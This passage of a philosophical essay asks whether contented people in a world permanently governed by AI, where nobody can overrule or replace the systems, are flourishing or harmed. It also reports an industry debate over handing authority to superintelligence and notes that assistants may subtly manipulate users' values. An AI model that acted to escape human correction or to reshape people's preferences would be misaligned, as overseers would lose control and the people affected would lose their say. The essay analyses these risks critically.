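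There is some evidence that people can work with values in this form. In one project that Edelman and colleagues report, an AI interviewer asked a representative sample of Americans what they would pay attention to when making a difficult choice, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations. Afterwards, 89% said that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. This is encouraging for resolving disagreements between people, but the project didn't test whether the method can detect when one person's preferences have adapted.

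Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Kanwal and Tran object that it specifies what coherent values would look like but not how to train a system to respect them. A persuasive assistant could also supply the missing reasons. It might convince the woman that nurses have little time to talk to patients, and her new preference would then fit her reasons. Edelman and colleagues say that distinguishing real help with moral questions from subtle manipulation is an open problem.

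### Letting go at the right time

Tomašev and colleagues propose that assistants should hold a user less closely to her values when those values no longer suit her circumstances, and more closely again once her values have caught up. In their simulations, this freed users from outdated values, and it worked better if the assistant also updated its record of users' values faster.

The proposal assumes that people ought to move towards the values that suit their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this is not always true, and give the example of a society abandoning its human rights protections. In such a society, an assistant that stopped holding people to their earlier values would help them adjust to losing their rights, whereas one that reminded them of what they used to believe might help them resist. The model does not distinguish between adapting to a tyranny and adapting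 to a fairer society.

### Protecting choice across a society

Sahoo proposes measures for whole societies. An index would track how much of the culture people still make, select and discuss with one another, and how diverse that culture is. Assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for minority cultures, would set binding standards for AI systems with wide cultural reach. Companies would need permission before releasing new kinds of AI system, because Sahoo doesn't expect people to object once their values have changed.

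The index has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how satisfied people are, but it measures who produces culture rather than which lives are open to people. The culture in which Jayamma learned to expect less than men was entirely human, and would have scored well on most of the index. Requiring permission also has a drawback, because a cautious assembly of villagers might have kept out cable television, which seems to have made some Indian women less accepting of violence by showing them other ways to live.

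Sahoo wants assemblies to act before AI has changed what their members value. This could work for the first assemblies, whose members would remember life without AI. Later members would have grown up with it and would need another source of comparison, such as records of what earlier assemblies wanted or contact with communities that had made different choices.

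## Would contented people in a locked-in world be flourishing or harmed?

If safeguards like these failed, people might end up comfortable in a world they could no longer change. In one such world, everyone is healthy, rich and satisfied. People choose their own friends, homes and pastimes, while AI systems decide how society develops, including which laws change, what scientists study and what children learn at school. The systems treat people well, but nobody can ever overrule or replace them.

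Joan was fifty when this arrangement became permanent. She had sat on her town council and missed it badly for several years. Now she gardens, and she wouldn't go back to politics even if she could. Her granddaughter Nell was born later and has never wanted to govern anything.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call this kind of outcome *permanent human disempowerment*, in which humanity loses any meaningful influence over where civilization is going and every realistic way of regaining it, though people may survive and prosper. Sienicki and Sienicki class this with human extinction and irreversible collapse. They don't think handing decisions to AI is enough to produce it, because people who can still replace the systems have only delegated their power.

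The table shows what the main theories of well-being, autonomy and freedom imply about the two women.

| View | Joan, who lived through the change | Nell, born afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Worse off only in the years she was unhappy | Doing well |
| Desire-satisfaction, actual wants | Worse off until she stopped wanting a say | Doing well |
| Desire-satisfaction, informed wants | Doing well if better information wouldn't change her mind | The same |
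| Objective list | Missing something, if a say in politics is on the list | The same |
| Autonomy: Colburn | Preference in doubt if it depends on an influence hidden from her | The same |
| Autonomy: Enoch | Preference less her own if an injustice to her shaped it | The same |
| Autonomy: Terlazzo | Preference more likely to be her own, since she once had a live alternative | Preference not fully her own, since she never had one |
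| Autonomy: Pettigrew | Depends how much room she had to judge her new life | Depends how much room her upbringing left her |
| Freedom: Berlin | Less free than before, whatever she wants | Less free politically than a voter today |
| Freedom: Pettit | Unfree, however kind the systems are | The same |
| Freedom: counting options | Freer, if she gained more options than she lost | Freer than most people today |
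| Freedom: Costella | Less room to express herself, if she still sees some good in politics | No loss, if she sees none |
| Freedom: flexibility | A loss if she might want a say again | Almost no loss if she never will |

Someone who measures freedom by counting options may rank Nell as freer than a voter today, because a rich society could offer her thousands of new pastimes, though she has lost the vote. Berlin and Pettit would deny that pastimes can replace political freedom. Even if they are right that she is less free, it doesn't follow that her life is going worse.

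### What a say is worth to someone who doesn't want one

Nussbaum's list includes control over one's political environment, so Joan and Nell both fall short by its standard, however good their doctors are. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) takes a similar position on economies in which AI can do most intellectual work. Ruan measures value by how much something helps people and communities flourish in the long run, and doesn't let gains in one respect offset a shortfall below a critical threshold in another.

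Other lists leave politics out. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, cite research in which flourishing covers health, satisfaction with life, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. Nell could do well in all of these. Laukkonen and colleagues would still have an objection, because they think people should decide for themselves which goals AI systems pursue on their behalf. They distinguish guidance that a person has authorized from goals that somebody else sets for her. Joan's generation may have voted for the new arrangement, but Nell never did, and she can't withdraw from it. (Nobody chooses the constitution they are born under either, but they can usually try to amend it.)

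One citizen acting alone among a hundred million has almost no influence over national politics today, so the loss to each person is probably modest as long as the systems go on treating people well. But Nell is missing more than a vote that would never have decided an election. A few thousand people who care about something can organize and sometimes win, and in local politics one stubborn councillor can save a library.

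Permanence makes that condition much harder to rely on. Say there is a 1% chance in any decade that the systems start treating people badly in some way. Over five hundred years, the chance of this happening at least once is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

Nell's descendants might suffer permanently from a mistake that a society able to change course might correct within a few years. Pettit's objection to living at someone else's discretion is therefore stronger here than in the case of a kind husband whose wife can leave him.

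Whether contented people are flourishing or harmed also depends on what else their lives contain. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows embryos in bottles, stunts those it intends for menial work, and teaches children in their sleep to like their place. Adults take a pleasant drug whenever they feel uneasy, and the rulers suppress serious art and science because these might upset people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a far more attractive world in which technology has solved all practical problems. People there could have greater abilities than ours and use them however they liked, but machines would do every useful task better, so Bostrom asks what would give their lives purpose.

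People might report being equally satisfied in Huxley's world and Bostrom's. An objective-list theorist would see a large difference, because Huxley's citizens lack knowledge and deep attachments, while Bostrom's could have both and lack mainly the experience of being needed. Joan and Nell could be living in either kind of world. Most readers find Huxley's world repellent, in large part because its citizens are stunted and drugged, which permanent rule by AI need not involve.

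### A society that makes the wants it satisfies

The systems that govern Nell may have caused her lack of interest in politics. If so, her world resembles Pettigrew's society of caring women and self-interested men, which satisfies the wants it has produced. AI could do this more thoroughly than any human society has because, as Ruan points out, it can shape people's wants while responding to them.

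Enoch's test is then circular in the way Pettigrew described, because whether Nell's wants are her own depends on whether her society is unjust, and vice versa. Asking Nell whether she approves of her wants wouldn't help, because her approval might have adapted too. She might be glad that she doesn't care about politics, and even glad to be the sort of person who is glad about that, because each level of her attitudes had adapted in turn.

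We could escape the circle by finding an injustice that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Nobody governs in Nell's world, so the arrangement doesn't favour one group over another, and someone who thinks of injustice as unequal treatment may find nothing to object to. But if people are entitled to a say in the rules they live under, the arrangement wrongs everyone equally, including those who don't mind.

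That entitlement seems plausible, since few people would excuse a dictator for denying the vote to all his subjects equally. The comparison isn't exact, because a dictator keeps for himself what he denies to others. A defender of Nell's world could say that no one there has the power she lacks.

Joan's case is easier. She wanted a say before the systems could have influenced her, so at least one of her preferences did not come from them.

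### People who would not otherwise have existed

Terlazzo could say that the change harmed the younger Joan, and that forcing the older Joan back into politics would harm her too. But Nell has no earlier self who lost anything. She might not have existed if people had kept control, so it is hard to say that their loss of control harmed her.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A change as large as the one Joan lived through would affect where people lived, whom they met and when they had children. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed without the change.

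We normally think that an act harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Nell would otherwise never have lived, and she is glad to be alive. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. In one of his examples, a community uses up its resources, and the people who live there centuries later are poorer than the inhabitants would have been if it had conserved them. But these poorer people would never have existed if the community had chosen conservation.

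Parfit's own response was that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anybody. He thought that if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse. We can therefore criticize the founders of Nell's world without showing that they harmed anyone, provided that people in a freer world would have had better lives. The comparison is much harder if the two worlds would have had different numbers of people.

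Some philosophers reply instead that an act can harm a person by putting her in a bad state, such as constant pain, even if she would not otherwise have existed. Nell is not in pain. She may be in a bad state if having no political power is bad in itself, but anyone who believes that already has a reason to put political power on the list of things that are good for people.

A more promising reply is that people can still be harmed after they are born. A child may exist only because her parents met as slaves on the same plantation. Her owner can't defend himself by saying that she owes her life to slavery, because he could free her today, and she would be the same person with a better life. Similarly, the non-identity problem applies only to decisions that affected whether Nell would be born. If the systems later teach her that politics is beneath her, they may leave her worse off than a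 better education would have, and she can object to that even if she has no complaint about the founding of her society.

This reply covers much of what troubles people about a locked-in world. It is weaker if the systems do nothing to discourage Nell and she never has an opportunity to govern. The systems could perhaps offer her one, but if even they cannot change the arrangement, nobody is like the slave owner, who could free the child today.

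### Being glad afterwards

The founders might say that Nell's happiness justifies what they did, because they could foresee that she and most others would be glad of it. Elizabeth Harman (2009) explains why this is not enough in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. The founders' reasoning seems to depend on a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. If a person reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she won't be less informed or a worse judge by then, she should prefer it now.

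Harman's counterexample, which Parfit had also discussed, is a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a child. If she has one, she will love him and reasonably be glad that she didn't wait, even if she recognizes that waiting would have made her life go much better. But she doesn't yet have that reason to prefer having him now, because he doesn't exist and she doesn't love him. A change in a person's attachments can change what it is reasonable for her to prefer, even if she learns nothing new.

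The girl would also be glad if she waited and had a different child at twenty-five, so the same reasoning would support both waiting and not waiting. Harman rejects the reply that either choice is therefore reasonable. She also denies that people should choose whatever would make them gladdest. Her example is a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. The mother would be intensely glad to have a fifth child if she had one, but only mildly glad to have been prudent if she didn't.

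Harman still thinks that future gladness is usually a good guide. If she spends the evening working on a paper instead of going to the cinema, she will be glad tomorrow because it was the better use of her time. Gladness is not a good guide when it comes from love for someone who exists because of the choice, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

Joan could be glad of the change for more than one reason. If she is glad because it cured her arthritis, her gladness is evidence in favour of the change. If she is glad because she can't imagine life without Nell, or because she no longer recognizes herself in the woman who enjoyed council meetings, her gladness is very weak evidence about whether the change was wise. A survey that recorded only whether people were glad would not distinguish between these reasons.

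This argument is attractive because it doesn't insult anyone. Harman also applies it to parents who decide whether to treat a baby's deafness, and she accepts that a deaf adult can reasonably be glad that nobody treated hers. (Her view that the parents should choose treatment assumes that deafness is worse for the child, which Barnes disputes, but the example of the fourteen-year-old doesn't depend on this.) In the same way, we could tell Nell that she is right to be glad of her life and that the founders were still wrong. The argument shows only that her gladness isn't enough to justify what they did, not that they were wrong.

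### Futures that nobody gets to live

Even if the arrangement harmed nobody, it might have prevented something much better. People who kept control might have discovered ways of living that neither they nor the systems had thought of. No particular person misses out on a future that never happens, so comparing Nell's life with the life she might have had would not reveal this loss. It is still a reason to regret the arrangement for its effect on history as a whole.

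Locking a society in also prevents futures that are worse, including wars and tyrannies. Let the value of Nell's world be 7, and suppose that a society that stayed open would have an even chance of ending up at 9 or at 4. The open society is worth 6.5 on average, so locking in looks better. But the founders could also have waited for thirty years to see how things were going, and locked in the 7 only if the prospects were poor. Waiting would then have been worth

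½ × 9 + ½ × 7 = 8.

The founders therefore had to show that acting at once was better than waiting, which is harder than showing that their world is better than an average open one. They might have been able to show this if waiting was dangerous. If a catastrophe worth 0 had a chance r of happening in the meantime, waiting was worth 8(1 − r), which is more than 7 only if r is less than one in eight. Someone who believes that rival governments or companies are about to do something disastrous could reasonably think the risk was higher.

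### Have our own values adapted?

These ratings depend on somebody's judgement of what makes a future good, and a defender of Nell's world can ask why we should be the ones to judge. Pettigrew notes that even the most privileged people have limited options and often come to value what is available to them. Everyone who finds Nell's life alarming grew up in a society that people had to govern because nothing else could. They may value self-government partly for that reason, as a miner may take pride in the courage his work demands. The miner's grandchildren lose nothing by working somewhere safer, even if he thinks it has made them weak.

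People also tend to prefer what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their less reliable service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

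Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase something, we should ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she needs to explain why the present amount is the best. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to proposals for raising human intelligence, which many people oppose although hardly anyone would want to lower intelligence. We could also apply it to the share of public decisions that people leave to AI. Someone who opposes any increase in that share, but wouldn't take back any decision AI already makes, may simply be attached to the present share.

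People can pass the test in several ways. Bostrom and Ord accept that a change may take too much money or effort to carry out, or that its possible losses may outweigh its possible gains. The second answer is strong here because people who permanently hand over power can't reverse the decision if it turns out badly. Someone can also pass the test by wanting to move in the opposite direction. Many people think citizens already have too little influence over companies and governments, so they can oppose giving more power to AI without believing that the present balance is ideal.

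The test is also less decisive about very large changes. It relies on the fact that a small change in one direction or the other will usually be an improvement, unless things are already at their best. That gives us little reason to think that moving to the far end of the scale, where people decide nothing about their society's future, would be an improvement.

In a second version of the test, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water dulls everyone's mind, and that people take a permanent treatment that restores their intelligence to its old level. Years later, the poison disappears. Hardly anyone would then want to lower people's intelligence to its old level, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the treatment would have been a good idea even without the poison.

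In a similar case for government, a disease makes people bad at planning, so they let AI systems take over public decisions, and society is as well governed as before. Then somebody finds a cure. Anyone who would still leave the systems in charge has a reason to favour handing over power today. But many people would want to take the decisions back, as a recovered patient wants to manage her own money again. Status quo bias can't explain that wish, because by then the systems are the status quo. People would also be much more reluctant to hand over power in the first place if they could never take it back.

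The test applies to Nell too. She doesn't want people to take back any decisions from the systems, but she probably wouldn't want the systems to start choosing her friends either. If so, she needs to explain why the current division of decisions between people and the systems is the right one.

A defender could add that groups have lost power before without any great tragedy. European aristocrats once ruled most of the continent, and their descendants live well without ruling it. This is a fair reason not to treat every loss of power as a disaster. However, most of those descendants can vote and stand for office like everyone else, so they lost only their privileged share of power.

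### The dispute of November 2026

People who build AI have begun to argue about such questions in public. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it would be irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta spoke against giving up human control.

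Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that Mills had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

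Amodei's distinction is useful, but a society could hand over one task after another until its voters had little left to decide. As Sienicki and Sienicki suggest, its control would then depend on whether it could still take the tasks back. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people may soon stop understanding finance, politics or science. If he is right, they might keep the legal power to overrule AI without knowing when to use it.

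The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a more complete handover. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as saying that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose humanity's direction. Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that the AI was fully aligned, or how most of humanity could consent. Alexander's condition matters because people who gave up the power to correct the AI would have to be right about its alignment the first time.

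Many people in the industry seem to expect such an outcome without wanting it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's view that people in the industry agree on this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Someone who builds AI at a large laboratory told Teslo that permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative. He is resigned to it now, but he may come to like the idea before it happens, as the voters did in Kay and colleagues' election study.

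### What could people inside find out?

Joan and Nell would find it very hard to tell whether their contentment was a sign of a good life. Elster's farm labourer could go back to the farm, but nobody in Joan and Nell's world can reopen the closed option to see whether the two of them would take it. They also can't compare themselves with people elsewhere who still govern themselves, because there are none.

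Their satisfaction would be very weak evidence. Say that 95% of people would be content in a locked-in world that was good for them, and 90% in one that they had merely got used to. If both kinds of world seemed equally likely at first, finding that Nell was content would raise the chance that hers was the good kind from 50% to

95 / (95 + 90) ≈ 51%.

If she were discontented, it would fall to 5 / (5 + 10), or about 33%. A few discontented people would therefore be more informative than many contented ones. Surveying everyone would not solve the problem, because nobody would know beforehand how many contented people to expect in either kind of world.

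For a while, Joan's generation could describe what self-government was like. They might remember the council as better or worse than it was, but they would be the last people who had lived both with and without self-government. After they died, Nell would have to rely on diaries, old films and history books. She might also wonder whether the systems had chosen the books, if they decide what children learn at school.

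She could still look for signs that people had failed to adapt. By Breakey's argument, for example, widespread learned helplessness would suggest that they needed more control. But people in Nell's world have plenty of control over their private lives, which may be enough to keep them cheerful. The systems might also let a few towns run their own schools for ten years and then ask whether they wanted to stop. That would show whether people who had tried governing something came to value it, though running a school would still give a town no say in where civilization is going.

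Better evidence would have to be gathered before the arrangement became permanent. A region could let AI systems govern it for twenty years, with a guarantee that its people would then take over again, and researchers could ask residents before, during and after the trial what they wanted. But the guarantee might affect their answers. Like Gilbert and Ebert's students who could still exchange their photographs, people who knew they would get their government back might remain more critical of the systems than Joan and Nell, who know they never will.
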